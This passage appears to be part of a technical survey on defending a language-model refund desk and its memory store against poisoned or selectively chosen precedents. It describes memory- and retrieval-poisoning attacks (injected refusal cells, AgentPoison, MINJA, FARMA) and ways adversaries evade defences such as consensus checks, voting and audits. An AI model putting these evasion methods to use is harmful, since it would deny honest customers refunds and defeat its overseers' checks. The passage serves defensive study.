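A simpler approach separates records that have passed an approved process from those that haven't. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMBRANE*, tested this approach on a filter that decides which requests a language model should refuse. The filter retrieves stored "cells", each describing when to refuse a certain kind of request and when to allow a similar harmless one. A bad cell can make the filter refuse requests from honest users.

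In the more damaging test, the adversary wrote bad cells directly into the store. At the higher of two poisoning rates, the filter refused 32.1% of harmless requests, up from 10.8%. Choi and colleagues then multiplied the similarity score of every unvetted cell by 0.1, and the refusal rate returned to 10.8%.

The multiplier works by excluding unvetted cells, much like Karunanidhi's heavier weight. Similarity in this system runs from 0 to 1 and equals $(1+\cos)/2$, where $\cos$ is the cosine between the two embeddings. An unvetted cell can therefore score at most 0.1. A vetted cell scores that little only if its cosine with the request is below −0.8, which almost never happens with ordinary text. The test included no honest unvetted cells, so it couldn't measure what the system would lose by excluding them.

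The other adversary had no access to the store and could only influence the feedback that the filter learns from. The resulting bad cells came through the normal learning process, so Choi and colleagues' multiplier gave them full weight and offered no protection. False refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. This effect is smaller, but an ordinary customer could carry out the attack.

A list of approved documents, or manifest, applies the same idea to a library. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, a master's thesis (He, November 2026), tested one on a system that answers questions about UK building rules. The system, LightRAG, retrieves passages and also builds a graph of the things they mention and how those things are related. The manifest contained a hash for each document, a short code that changes if anyone alters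 the text. A filter ranked passages from unlisted documents so low that they dropped out.

Five false passages targeted each of 72 questions. With no defence, the system gave the adversary's answer 15.7% of the time and a correct answer 42.1% of the time. With the filter alone, it gave the adversary's answer 2.3% of the time and a correct answer 85.7% of the time.

Any loss of accuracy depended on a separate part of the filter, which penalised passages found by only one of the system's search methods. Accuracy on an unpoisoned library did not change in one version, but it fell by 32 points in another that searched the graph differently. The manifest can't have caused that drop, since it listed every document in the unpoisoned library.

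A manifest's drawback should appear when it omits a genuine document. To measure this, the thesis added a real 2026 amendment to the fire-safety rules and wrote 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment, 16 with it listed and 17 with it unlisted, so leaving it off the list did not seem to reduce accuracy.

The filter had kept out the amendment's passages, but the amendment's wording still reached the model through the descriptions in the graph, which carry no record of their source. This happened for 14 of the 16 questions where the wording was distinctive enough to trace. False content reached the model the same way. The manifest seemed to have no drawback in He's test because unlisted content could get past it. Blocking this route would remove more of the false content, but it would probably also remove the genuine amendment until someone added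 it to the manifest.

A manifest suits the desk's written policy, which has one publisher and rarely changes. But a case store grows with every decision, and a list of approved cases would have to cover every complaint the supervisor has properly decided, including any that an adversary chose.

### True cases with honest origins

In the earlier example of selection, one true and correctly approved complaint was enough to make the software approve claims that the policy excludes.

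A provenance check on that case would show that a real guest with a real booking wrote the complaint from their own account, and that the guest was entitled to complain and the supervisor to decide. A call to the host would confirm that the complaint was true. Nothing about the case would lower it in Karunanidhi's ranking, Louck's gate would register a decision from a trusted member of staff, and a manifest would list the case. The same is true of the three weak complaints whose correct refusals led DeepSeek to refuse the guest with the cold shower.

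A mistaken decision also passes this check if the clerk who made it had the authority to do so. It may even gain influence, because a ranking like the one in Aegis gives records from trusted staff a bonus whether or not the staff were right.

Checking where a record came from still makes it harder for an outsider to forge a supervisor's decision, alter an old one or pass off their own claim as the host's. Their remaining option is to choose which true cases the supervisor decides, which takes more effort and more knowledge of the desk.

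Good records of origin also make errors easier to repair. If every decision lists the precedents it relied on, a supervisor who deletes a wrong approval can trace the chain of later approvals that relied on it.

### Many accounts, one party

Knowing which account sent a request does not reveal who controls the account. One party can therefore pose as many, which is called a Sybil attack. Louck's design resists this where accounts vouch for one another, because untrusted accounts cannot provide a trusted confirmation, however many there are.

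The test for trusted sources is stricter. Two of them count as independent only if they have separate identities, separate administrators and no shared source of data. In a test on three models, an adversary who had compromised two trusted sources with a common administrator succeeded 67% of the time against a gate that only counted sources, and never succeeded against a gate that checked for the connection. An adversary who had compromised two independent sources still succeeded 67% of the time against that second gate.

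This helps less at a refund desk, because an adversary's accounts don't need to vouch for each other. Each account files its own complaint, the supervisor rules on it, and the ruling becomes a precedent that carries the supervisor's authority in later decisions.

The desk can look for accounts that share details such as a payment card, device or address. It could then apply Karunanidhi's idea of a cap to each group of linked accounts, so that no group supplies more than one of the three retrieved precedents. None of these studies tested this. The cap would sometimes be unfair, since relatives share cards and everyone in a holiday block may use the same wifi. But the only penalty would be that some honest cases appear less often as precedents, which is milder than refusing someone a refund.

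Linking accounts works only if one party runs them. If a landlord's rival had organised the forty guests with lukewarm showers in the earlier example, the desk would find forty people with their own bookings and payment cards, and no record naming the rival. It would be right to treat the guests as separate customers.

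## Checking whether records agree

The desk could not connect the forty guests to the landlord's rival, but it can still compare their cases with the rest of the record. In a consistency review, the desk can check whether its stored cases agree with one another, whether each case follows the written policy, and whether the cases retrieved for one request all lead to the same answer. A store can pass one check and fail another. If a clerk misreads the 72-hour deadline and approves every late report, the clerk's decisions agree with one another, but they all break the policy.

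### When a past decision binds a new one

Two complaints can have opposite outcomes without conflicting, because their facts may differ in a way that matters. *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (Horty, 2011) gave an account of when they do conflict, now known as the reason model. It describes each case by its factors, which are facts that count for one side or the other. The decider gives a reason made up of factors that favor the winning side. The decision ranks that reason above all the losing side's factors in that case, and later deciders must not reverse the ranking. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* describes courts as building a shared ranking of reasons in this way, one case at a time.

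Suppose a guest had no hot water but reported it late, and the supervisor approved a refund because there was no hot water. That decision ranks "no hot water" above "reported late", which affects later complaints.

| Factors for a refund | Factors against | What the desk may do |
|---|---|---|
| No hot water, photograph | Reported late | Must approve |
| No hot water | Reported late, host offered another flat | Either, but a refusal must rely at least partly on the host's offer |
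| Lukewarm water | Reported late | Either |

In 2022, Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, restated the model and gave a short test for conflict. Let an approved case have facts $X_1$ and reason $R_1$, and a refused case have facts $X_2$ and reason $R_2$. The two decisions are inconsistent when

$$R_1\subseteq X_2\quad\text{and}\quad R_2\subseteq X_1$$

A set of cases is inconsistent if it contains at least one pair with opposite decisions where the reason for each decision was also present in the other case.

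Suppose the desk refuses the complaint in the second row and records only "reported late" as its reason. This conflicts with the approval of the other complaint, which was also late and also about having no hot water. If the desk records "reported late, and the host offered another flat", the decisions don't conflict. The facts and labels are the same whichever reason the desk records, so a store that keeps only facts and labels doesn't show whether the decisions conflict.

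Such a store can still use a coarser test, called the result model. A precedent then binds only claims at least as strong as the winner's, meaning they have every factor that favoured the winner and no additional factor against them. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives an example in which a company won its case even though it had voluntarily told outsiders its trade secret. A second company, which had kept its secret until a deceitful rival obtained it, lost its case. The two decisions are inconsistent because the stronger claim failed and the weaker one succeeded.

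A computer can quickly check the 152,100 pairs in a store with 390 approvals and 390 refusals. Turning complaints into factors is harder, because a person or a model has to decide whether "the shower went cold" counts as no hot water or lukewarm water, and the guest chooses the wording.

### Stores that already contain conflicts

A large store probably contains some conflicts already. If it does, a rule that every decision must keep the store consistent would forbid every decision. Canavotto develops Horty's suggestion that a new decision should add no inconsistency. She proves that at least one decision is always permitted, and that checking a proposed decision takes at most $p+2q$ comparisons, where $p$ is the number of past decisions for the other side and $q$ is the number for the same side. For the store of 780 cases, the maximum is 1,170 comparisons.

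This rule is weak against repeated errors. Suppose a guest had no hot water, and a clerk wrongly refuses the guest because the report was late, despite the earlier approval. If the refusal gets past the check, the store then contains a conflict. A second identical refusal adds no new conflict, so it passes, as does every later copy.

The desk therefore needs a way to decide which of two conflicting precedents counts. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, formalise the approach of common-law courts. Applied to a refund desk, with the supervisor above the software, it has five steps:

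1. Keep only earlier cases that are relevant to the new one.
2. Keep only decisions by someone whose decisions bind the present decider.
3. Drop any decision that someone with the power to do so has since overruled.
4. Drop decisions by the present decider that ignored a binding precedent.
5. From the rest, take those by the highest decider and follow the most recent.

Suppose the software has to decide whether to approve a late report. The supervisor approved a similar one in January and refused another in June, after the company had authorised a change of approach. Last week the software itself approved a third. If only the supervisor's decisions are binding, the software doesn't have to follow its own approval. The June refusal overruled the January approval, so the software refuses the new report.

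The procedure always gives one answer if at least one binding precedent remains and the remaining decisions by the highest decider have a clear order in time. It can fail when two decisions are nearly simultaneous. Di Florio and colleagues let a court treat cases from the same day or week as simultaneous, because neither decider could have read the other's reasons. If two supervisors of equal rank disagreed in the same week, the software would give no answer.

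The scheme makes it easy to change policy, but it gives great weight to the highest authority's latest decision. A lower court can't disregard a higher court's decision, even if the higher court ignored a binding precedent. If the supervisor carelessly contradicts twenty earlier decisions, the software must follow the new decision until the supervisor corrects it. The model also doesn't specify which decisions count as relevant. At a desk, the search would probably determine this, and a guest's wording influences the search.

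### Deleting cases that disagree with their neighbours

An older approach, case-base editing, deletes conflicting cases instead of ranking them. It began with a method Wilson published in 1972 for nearest-neighbour classifiers. The method compares each stored case with its closest neighbours, often three, and deletes the case if most of them have a different label. This removes many random labelling errors, because a mislabelled case usually sits among correctly labelled ones.

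An adversary who controls a correct case's neighbours can use Wilson's method to remove that case. On the earlier line of hot-water complaints, refunds are due up to 0.50. Suppose the store has approvals at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.48, and refusals at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Wilson's method keeps all seven. An adversary then brings two true complaints at 0.51 and 0.52, and the supervisor correctly refuses both.

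The three closest neighbours of the approval at 0.48 are now the two new refusals and the approval at 0.3. Since two of the three are refusals, the method deletes the approval at 0.48. It keeps the two new refusals because each has the other as a matching neighbour.

| Store | Boundary | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the two complaints | 0.59 | Approves 0.50 to 0.59 |
| With them, no editing | 0.495 | Refuses 0.495 to 0.50 |
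| With them, after editing | 0.405 | Refuses 0.405 to 0.50 |

The two refusals would have made the software more accurate without editing, but with editing, nearly a tenth of all guests wrongly lose their refunds, even though every stored case was correct.

Delany and Cunningham's 2004 method for spam filters looks instead for cases that cause others to be misclassified. It deletes such a case only if the cases it helped classify correctly are still classified correctly without it. In this example, the method would keep the approval at 0.48. It would identify the two refusals as the cause of that approval's misclassification, but each refusal is needed to classify the other correctly, so it would delete nothing. The method still evaluates cases only against other cases, and an adversary who knows how it works can plan for it.

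A desk can also keep a doubtful case but give it less influence, which makes it easier for a supervisor to restore the case later. *MemGuard* (2026) adds confidence scores and links between conflicting records to an agent's memory, then ranks risky records lower and retires stale ones. In all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, it outperformed the strongest earlier memory system tested. The tests measured task performance, not resistance to an adversary.

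### Comparing a case with the written policy

Checking the stored cases against the policy can reveal errors even when the cases all agree with one another. A reviewer with the policy would probably have caught most of the wrong labels in the refund experiments, since the annotators there could decide the near-copies from the policy alone.

Checking decisions against the policy helps much less with close calls. The check may find nothing wrong whether the desk approves or refuses a refund for the guest whose shower turns cold after ten minutes. If the store of past decisions drifts towards leniency in small steps, the check can't stop the drift within the range that the policy leaves open. It should stop the drift before the desk refunds showers that work perfectly, since the policy clearly excludes them.

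### Comparing the conclusions from different cases

A check at retrieval can take the new request into account, which a check of the store alone cannot. A-MemGuard, presented at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, looks for a retrieved record that leads the agent somewhere the others don't. As Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, describe it, the process has five steps:

1. The agent retrieves several related records, four in the main tests.
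2. For each record separately, the model explains how it bears on the request. It then reduces the explanation to a chain of things and the relations between them.
3. A language model works out the consensus of the chains and marks each chain as consistent with it or not.
4. The agent drops the records behind the inconsistent chains and saves those chains in a separate memory of "lessons".
5. Before acting, the agent compares its plan with the saved lessons. If it finds a similar one, it reconsiders the plan.

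At a refund desk, three precedents might lead to "check the deadline, then refuse" and a fourth to "skip the check and approve". The system would drop the fourth and turn its steps into a warning.

Wei and colleagues tested this against AgentPoison, an attack that writes malicious records into memory. Without a defence, the attack succeeded every time on an agent that answers questions about medical records, both in getting its malicious record retrieved and in the final result. DPR and REALM in the table are retrieval systems.

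| Model and retriever | Attack success at retrieval, defended (%) | Final attack success, defended (%) | Accuracy on honest tasks, undefended → defended (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 2.13 | 36.17 | 83.0 → 71.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPR | 2.12 | 36.17 | 62.5 → 63.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 2.13 | 12.77 | 76.6 → 75.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, REALM | 0.00 | 6.38 | 48.9 → 39.2 |

According to the abstract on the conference page for *A-MemGuard*, the defence cuts attack success by over 95%, which fits the retrieval column. The final success rate, which matters more to a desk, fell by between 64% and 94%. Performance on honest tasks fell by between zero and almost 12 percentage points, although the other defences tested reduced it more.

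In a test closer to what a customer could do, the adversary planted records by asking ordinary questions. Attack success fell from 66.7% to 25.6% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66.3% to 23.3% with Llama.

It isn't clear how much of this comes from comparing records. The judging model's printed instructions also include checking whether each chain is safe, so it may reject some chains just because they look harmful. When Wei and colleagues instead measured only how far each chain's embedding lay from the group average, at least 72.3% of the attacks on the medical agent still succeeded at every threshold tested. The language model's judgement was clearly important, but it has less evidence to use when nothing in a record looks harmful.

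The comparison stopped more attacks when the system retrieved more records. With two records, 42.13% of attacks succeeded, and with eight, 4.25% did. A desk that retrieves three precedents is near the weaker end of that range. The defence also roughly doubled the text the models had to process, from about 3,600 to 7,800 tokens (short pieces of text).

A-MemGuard's design assumes that malicious records are a small minority. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack, FARMA, that fills the store with forged records that agree with one another. According to the paper, A-MemGuard then fails because the forgeries have become the consensus. The assumption also fails if most of the retrieved records are genuine but were misleadingly selected. On Pan and colleagues' benchmark, an adapted version of A-MemGuard lowered average attack success only from 58.8% to 50.6%.

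### What a vote can guarantee

Majority voting turns the minority assumption into an exact condition. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defence called RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question once for each retrieved passage, or small group of passages, without access to the others. The system then combines the answers, and can do so by majority vote when the options are fixed, such as APPROVE and DENY.

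Isolation prevents a malicious passage from affecting the answers drawn from the other passages, so each one controls at most one vote. Suppose the system retrieves $k$ passages and the adversary controls at most $k'$ of them. Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the votes for the leading answer and the runner-up among the $k-k'$ honest passages. The adversary can't change the result if

$$n_1-n_2>k'$$

Suppose a desk retrieves five cases, gets a decision from each separately, and should refuse the request.

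| Adversary's cases | Honest votes | Worst result | Does the guarantee hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 refuse | Refused, 4 to 1 | Yes, 4 > 1 |
| 2 | 3 refuse | Refused, 3 to 2 | Yes, 3 > 2 |
| 3 | 2 refuse | Approved, 3 to 2 | No |
| 2 | 2 refuse, 1 approves | Approved, 3 to 2 | No |

The vote withstands two adversarial cases when the honest cases are unanimous, but not three. In the last row, two are enough to change the outcome because the honest cases disagree. Such disagreement is likely on borderline requests, so the guarantee is weakest where an adversary has the most to gain.

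The guarantee held often enough to be useful in factual question answering. With ten passages, one of them malicious, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer to 71% of multiple-choice questions with Mistral-7B and 69% with Llama 2. Without an attack, accuracy was 81% and 78%. On short-answer questions, the guarantee no longer held when five of the ten passages were malicious. The models are old, but the condition on the votes doesn't depend on the model.

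The later method *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) also gets one answer per document, but it tests every pair of answers for contradiction and keeps the largest set without any. It breaks ties in favor of documents that the search ranked higher. If three of five cases are adversarial and agree with each other, they could form the largest set. *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines numerical representations of many small samples of the retrieved texts. Its default test poisons one of eight texts (20%, rounded down).

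Isolation is particularly useful against fragments that mislead only together. If one record mentions a plumber's visit and another a cold shower next door, no single answer draws on both, so the model can't wrongly infer from the combination that a boiler is broken. The model also can't combine two honest records that together answer a question. Xiang and colleagues leave questions that need several passages to future work.

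At a refund desk, a case's vote may also differ from its label. In the refund experiments, strong claims made DeepSeek stricter towards the cold-shower guest even without labels. If one strong claim alone has the same effect, five correct approvals could produce five votes to refuse. The lead would then be as large as possible, so the guarantee would protect a bad decision.

Something else also has to limit $k'$. Xiang and colleagues point out that it is hard to control all of a search engine's top results. A case store gives less protection because guests choose their own wording. Capping the number of precedents from linked accounts would limit $k'$ when one party runs those accounts. Deshmukh and Das argue in *MemShield* that coordinated attacks show up in metadata, the data about each record, while existing defences check only content.

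### Why selected true cases pass

Suppose the supervisor always ranks the reasons in the same way, and an adversary chooses which cases the supervisor decides. However one-sided the choice, no two decisions will conflict, because any subset of a consistent set of decisions is consistent. Checking the cases against one another can show that some rule fits them all, but not that the software will infer the right rule.

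One example is the correct approval at 0.5 that moved the software's boundary to 0.6. It conflicts with no other decision, and it fits the policy if the policy draws the line at 0.5. The software errs between 0.5 and 0.6, where the store has no case to compare. The three correct refusals shown with the cold-shower request also agree with one another and with the policy, and a vote among them may well be unanimous.

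False records are easier to catch than true ones because they often contradict other records. The consistency check that Gao and colleagues tested worked far better against a single false record than against a falsehood split into plausible fragments. An adversary who uses only true cases avoids contradictions without planning to.

Comparing decisions with the written policy can help here if the reviewer checks the software's new decisions as well as its precedents. Wrongly approving a complaint at 0.58 breaks the supervisor's rule even though every precedent behind the approval is correct. The reviewer will notice the mistake only if the written policy determines the outcome of that complaint. If the policy leaves complaints between 0.4 and 0.6 open, only the supervisor can correct the mistake.

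### When the disagreement is honest

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes A-MemGuard as treating disagreement as a sign of an anomaly, but disagreement is often normal at a refund desk. DeepSeek was evenly split on the cold-shower complaint, so if six guests sent it and the system stored its own decisions, its records could easily include three approvals and three refusals of the same claim without any attack. If the system treated every conflict as an attack, most of its false alarms would be over close calls, and deleting those cases would remove the precedents it most needs.

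Rare exceptions have a similar problem. The guest who reported a broken boiler late because she was in hospital may be the only one approved among several who reported late. Wilson's method could delete her case, and A-MemGuard could drop it as an outlier. Under the reason model, her case doesn't conflict with the refusals if the supervisor recorded the hospital stay as part of the reason, because the other guests weren't in hospital. Recording reasons therefore protects honest exceptions and makes real conflicts easier to find.

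A change of policy is harder for these methods to handle. If the company decides in June to start refunding lukewarm showers, the first approvals will contradict years of refusals. A system that takes a vote among five retrieved cases will keep refusing until at least three of the five are new approvals, which could take months for an uncommon complaint. A-MemGuard could do more lasting harm by saving the reasoning behind the first correct approvals as a lesson in what to avoid. Di Florio and colleagues' approach handles the change at once, because the supervisor's latest decision overrides earlier ones.

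The desk can avoid much of this harm by sending conflicts to the supervisor instead of letting software delete a case. The supervisor can keep both decisions and record what distinguishes them, or mark one as overruled from a certain date. This takes time, and an adversary could waste more of the supervisor's time by submitting borderline complaints. The desk could start with conflicts that affect many current requests, and leave conflicting old decisions alone if no search has retrieved them for a year.

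## Auditing across many decisions

A selection of past cases can be misleading even if every case is true and was decided correctly. Such a selection passes a consistency review, and the harm appears only in later decisions. A cross-decision audit therefore examines many decisions together, along with the precedents each one used. It can find harm that origin labels and consistency reviews miss, but only after some customers have received the wrong answer.

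### What the desk has to log

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) determines what the record of a decision must contain by leaving out one item at a time and checking what a reader can no longer do without it. For a refund desk, the same test gives a fairly short list of required items.

| Logged item | What the desk can't do without it |
|---|---|
| The request, with its attachments | Decide the case again |
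| The submitter's account and the time | Group cases by who sent them and when |
| The retrieved precedents, each with its version | Test which one carried the decision, or find other decisions that used it |
| The decision, with the versions of the model and policy | Tell a change in the store from a change in the software |
| Whether the decision became a precedent, and who approved it | Follow an error into later decisions |

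Versions matter because records can change after a decision. If a supervisor corrects a fact sheet in May, an auditor who opens it in June reads different text from what the model was given in April. *Mnemosyne* (2026) describes a design for AI-generated workflows in which a correction replaces a record but the original stays available for audit. Rerunning a search later is a poor substitute for logging its results, because the store will have grown.

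A log can look complete and still be false, and no check of the record alone can show that it is true. Brandes damaged sample records in 164 ways, and the automatic validator caught every missing required field but none of the other defects. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records. Logs are safer if the software writes them at the moment of decision and staff cannot edit them.

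### Deciding again without the precedents

The simplest audit is to rerun a random sample of past requests with the same model and policy but no precedents. Because close calls vary between runs, the desk should run each request several times with its original precedents and several times without. The difference between the two approval rates is the effect of the precedents.

A gap doesn't prove manipulation. Designers add precedents to change decisions, and even correctly labelled ones can make decisions worse. Rerunning the sample with last quarter's copy of the store may be more informative. The model, policy and requests then stay the same, so any consistent difference comes from cases that the desk has added or changed since. A person still has to judge whether those cases made the decisions better or worse.

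### Why averages hide the damage

Suppose the precedents raise the approval rate from $p_1=0.5$ to $p_2=0.6$. To detect this, the desk needs $n$ decisions in each group:

$$n=\frac{(1.960+0.842)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}=\frac{7.85\times(0.25+0.24)}{0.01}\approx 385$$

The value 1.960 limits false alarms to 5% of comparisons where nothing has changed. The value 0.842 gives the desk an 80% chance of noticing a real change of this size.

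That number is manageable, but it holds only if the precedents affect every request. A manipulated case affects only the requests that retrieve it, and the other requests dilute the effect. The required sample grows with the square of the dilution.

| Share of requests affected | Shift in the overall approval rate | Decisions needed per group | Time to collect one group at 1,000 decisions a day |
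|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 points | 385 | Less than a day |
| One in ten | 1 point | About 39,200 | 39 days |
| One in a hundred | 0.1 point | About 3.9 million | Almost 11 years |

The desk therefore has to compare similar cases instead of watching its overall approval rate. If it looks only at the affected 1% of its requests, about ten a day, the shift is again 10 points, and 385 decisions arrive in 39 days. A natural way to group requests is by the precedent they retrieved, which the log records.

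Testing many groups produces more false alarms. A desk that tests 100 groups at the 5% level can expect about five alarms even if nobody has manipulated anything. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, it would have to test each group at the 0.05% level, which raises the number of decisions it needs per group from 385 to about 916.

Reruns are quicker than waiting for customers, since the desk can repeat one suspicious request as often as it likes. Large effects also take fewer runs to detect. In the refund experiments, precedents that wrongly labelled weak claims APPROVE raised DeepSeek's approval rate from 51.5% to 76.7%. About 53 runs with the precedents and 53 without them would be enough to detect a shift that large. The results would apply only to that one request, though, so the desk would have to test several.

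### Finding the precedents that carry a decision

When a group of decisions looks wrong, the desk can change the precedents and rerun the requests, as Yao and colleagues did when they swapped labels. Relabelling a past case shows whether the decision depends on that case's recorded outcome, and removing it shows whether the case matters at all. A desk that uses a model like Opus especially needs the removal test, because the facts of past cases affected Opus's decisions, while their labels had no clear average effect.

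Removing one precedent at a time misses harm that either of two cases could cause alone, as the removal tests on MemPoison illustrated. With only three precedents, the desk can try all eight combinations, from none to all three. It should also repeat the test while letting the search replace the removed precedents, because the fourth-ranked case may be a near-copy of one of them.

Gao and colleagues combined the removal results with logs of what their screens had admitted and what the search had returned, to see where their defences had worked. With all three sources, an auditor can tell whether a bad record failed because a screen blocked it, the search did not return it, or the model ignored it.

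A precedent that determines a decision may still be a good one. The exception for the guest in hospital, for example, might be the right basis for deciding the next hospital case. For this reason, *StateWise* (2026), which deals with the records that coding agents reuse, treats influence and validity as separate questions.

#### MemAudit

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, automate the search for agents that have already done something harmful. For each harmful event, the method removes one retrieved record at a time from the store, runs the request again and measures how far the harm falls. It also measures how strongly each record in the store contradicts similar ones. After putting the two measures on a common scale, it ranks each record $m$ by

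$$\text{score}(m)=0.6\cdot\text{influence}(m)+0.4\cdot\text{contradiction}(m)$$

and deletes the records at the top. Tan and colleagues tested it against MINJA, the attack that poisons a memory through ordinary questions. The next table gives the attack's success rate before and after the audit. In each row, random deletion removed as many records as the full method did.

| Agent and model | Before (%) | Random deletion (%) | Influence only (%) | Contradiction only (%) | Both (%) |
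|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, GPT-4o | 70.0 | 74.0 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| Multiple choice, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0 | 49.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 |
| Multiple choice, DeepSeek | 70.0 | 70.0 | 28.0 | 49.0 | 10.0 |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 | 48.3 | 47.2 | 0.0 |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0 | 82.2 | 46.1 | 45.0 | 0.0 |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0 | 77.7 | 45.6 | 50.0 | 0.0 |

The combination works far better than either measure alone, but it is sensitive to the weights, and a desk wouldn't know the best weight in advance. With the weight on influence raised from 0.6 to 0.8, the attack on GPT-4o still succeeded 29% of the time on multiple-choice questions and 31% in shopping.

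The tables don't show how many honest records the method deleted by mistake. In the multiple-choice test, attack success equaled the error rate on attacked questions, so a result of zero implies that enough good records survived to answer those questions, but it doesn't show whether honest records survived in the rest of the store.

The method also stops working quite suddenly as the share of poisoned records grows. In the multiple-choice test, it removed all or nearly all of the attack when a fifth of the stored records were poisoned. When a quarter were poisoned, the attack still succeeded 60%, 40% and 70% of the time on the three models, compared with 70%, 50% and 70% before the audit. At that share, the poisoned records supported one another, so removing one changed little and few stood out. The study did not test whether the share that matters is the share among similar cases. If it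 is, an adversary could poison enough of a refund desk's records on one kind of request to defeat the audit there, using only a small fraction of all its records.

Tan and colleagues could define harm precisely, for instance as the shopping agent buying the attacker's product, but a refund desk first has to establish that a refund was wrong. If a selection of true cases caused the wrong refund, those cases contradict nothing, and the method would have to rely on the influence measure alone.

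#### RAGOrigin

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin, a method for tracing wrong answers in question-answering systems. The method starts when a user reports an answer as wrong.

1. It ranks all texts by similarity to the question and gives them to the model in blocks of five, to see which blocks reproduce the wrong answer. It stops as soon as only half of the blocks tried so far have done so.
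2. It scores each text in those blocks on its similarity to the question, on how well a small language model can predict the question from it, and on how well that model can predict the wrong answer from it.
3. It standardises and averages the three scores, then sorts the texts into two clusters. The cluster with the higher average counts as poisoned.

In the main tests of nine attacks on five datasets, RAGOrigin flagged at most 3% of honest texts and missed less than 1% of poisoned ones. Removing the flagged texts cut the attacks' success rates from between 69% and 100% to at most 1%. Each trace took about two seconds and cost at most \$0.0004.

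These error rates apply only to the texts in the tested blocks. On one dataset, between 36% and 50% of those texts were poisoned, so the test was very different from searching a whole store. Sorting texts into two clusters also always flags some of them, even when none are poisoned. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by first asking the model the question without any texts. If it gives the same wrong answer, the mistake is the model's own. This check recognised 97% of the mistakes that occurred without an attack.

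The safeguard is unreliable for close calls such as the cold-shower request, which DeepSeek may approve when given no precedents but refuse when given correct ones. A desk that ran RAGOrigin on that refusal could easily conclude that someone had poisoned the store, and then delete correct cases.

RAGOrigin also assumes that the reported mistake is real. A landlord could report a correct refund as a mistake and get the honest precedents behind it removed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend that a person verify the reports.

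### Who sent the cases, when, and how close they were

The desk can find some patterns without any reruns by grouping its precedents by submitter, by time and by how close each case was to the line between approval and refusal. One way to measure closeness is to have the software decide the case repeatedly without precedents. An approval rate near 50% marks a close call.

Suppose one in ten hot-water complaints is a close call, but several accounts that share a payment card have sent twelve complaints, nine of them close calls. If each complaint had the usual one-in-ten chance, a group of twelve would have that many close calls about once in six million. There may still be an innocent explanation, such as a company that always books its staff into the same building with an old boiler.

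An adversary can defeat this check by using twelve unconnected accounts, so that each has only one close call, as a tenth of honest complainants do. The desk can still group close calls by subject and time. If it normally receives five a week about hot water, twelve extra in one week make 17, which would happen by chance about once in 50,000 weeks. But if the adversary sends one a week for twelve weeks, the weekly count rises only to about six, and 38% of ordinary weeks have six or more.

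An adversary who goes slowly gives honest cases more time to disrupt the plan. Going slowly also doesn't hide the adversary's cases from a removal test, which measures a record's effect regardless of who sent it. RAGOrigin does not use the sender's identity either. Its error rates stayed about as low when several independent attackers targeted the same question, though Zhang and colleagues did not test one party posing as many.

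Word spreading on a travel forum, or a cold week in January, would produce the same bursts as an attack. The desk could wait until a supervisor has looked at the cases in a burst before using them as precedents.

### Tracing a known mistake

When a complaint or spot check reveals a plainly wrong decision, the desk can trace it back to the precedents that determined it and check who supplied their facts and who decided them. In a self-written store, those precedents were based on earlier ones, so the desk keeps tracing until it reaches a person's decision or a false statement.

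The forward trace starts from the bad record and lists every decision that retrieved it, then every decision that retrieved one of those decisions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, proposes that every action keep a link to the records that justified it, so that an auditor can trace a bad record to a limited set of decisions to repair. Few systems offer this. Of the memory management stages that the survey looked for in 435 works, rolling back changes was the least common.

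The limited set can still be large. A bad precedent that ten requests retrieve each day reaches 300 decisions in a month, and in a self-written store those 300 may all have become precedents. Many will have retrieved the bad record without depending on it. To find the ones that did depend on it, the desk could run each request 53 times with the record and 53 times without it, for a total of 31,800 runs. To test later generations, the desk has to remove the whole suspected family at once, because a decision that relied on a copy won't change when only the original is missing.

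### Repairing the store and the decisions

Deleting a bad record stops the search from returning it but leaves its effects in place. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a made-up secret, let the memory system build a summary, and then deleted the original record. When asked directly, the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still revealed the secret in 68% of cases on one set of tests and 64% on another. Agents that had not been given the secret never produced it.

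This is not surprising, because the summary repeated the original text. In a further test, the memory held only the separate parts of a secret and a public rule for joining them, and three models still reconstructed the secret in 62% to 99% of cases. Recovery fell to zero when the researchers also deleted everything that the log traced to the original and rebuilt the summaries from what remained. They note that this required a complete record of where each item came from.

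*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that follows such links automatically. In its example, an agent wrongly believes that order 841 qualifies for a refund. When someone withdraws that belief, the system also withdraws conclusions drawn from it and sets aside any summary that used it, to be rebuilt from other sources. It marks reversible actions for reversal, but if the agent has already paid the refund, it can only flag the payment. A program checked 5.5 million states of a small version of the system and found no incomplete repairs. However, the system can't repair a conclusion if nobody recorded where it came from.

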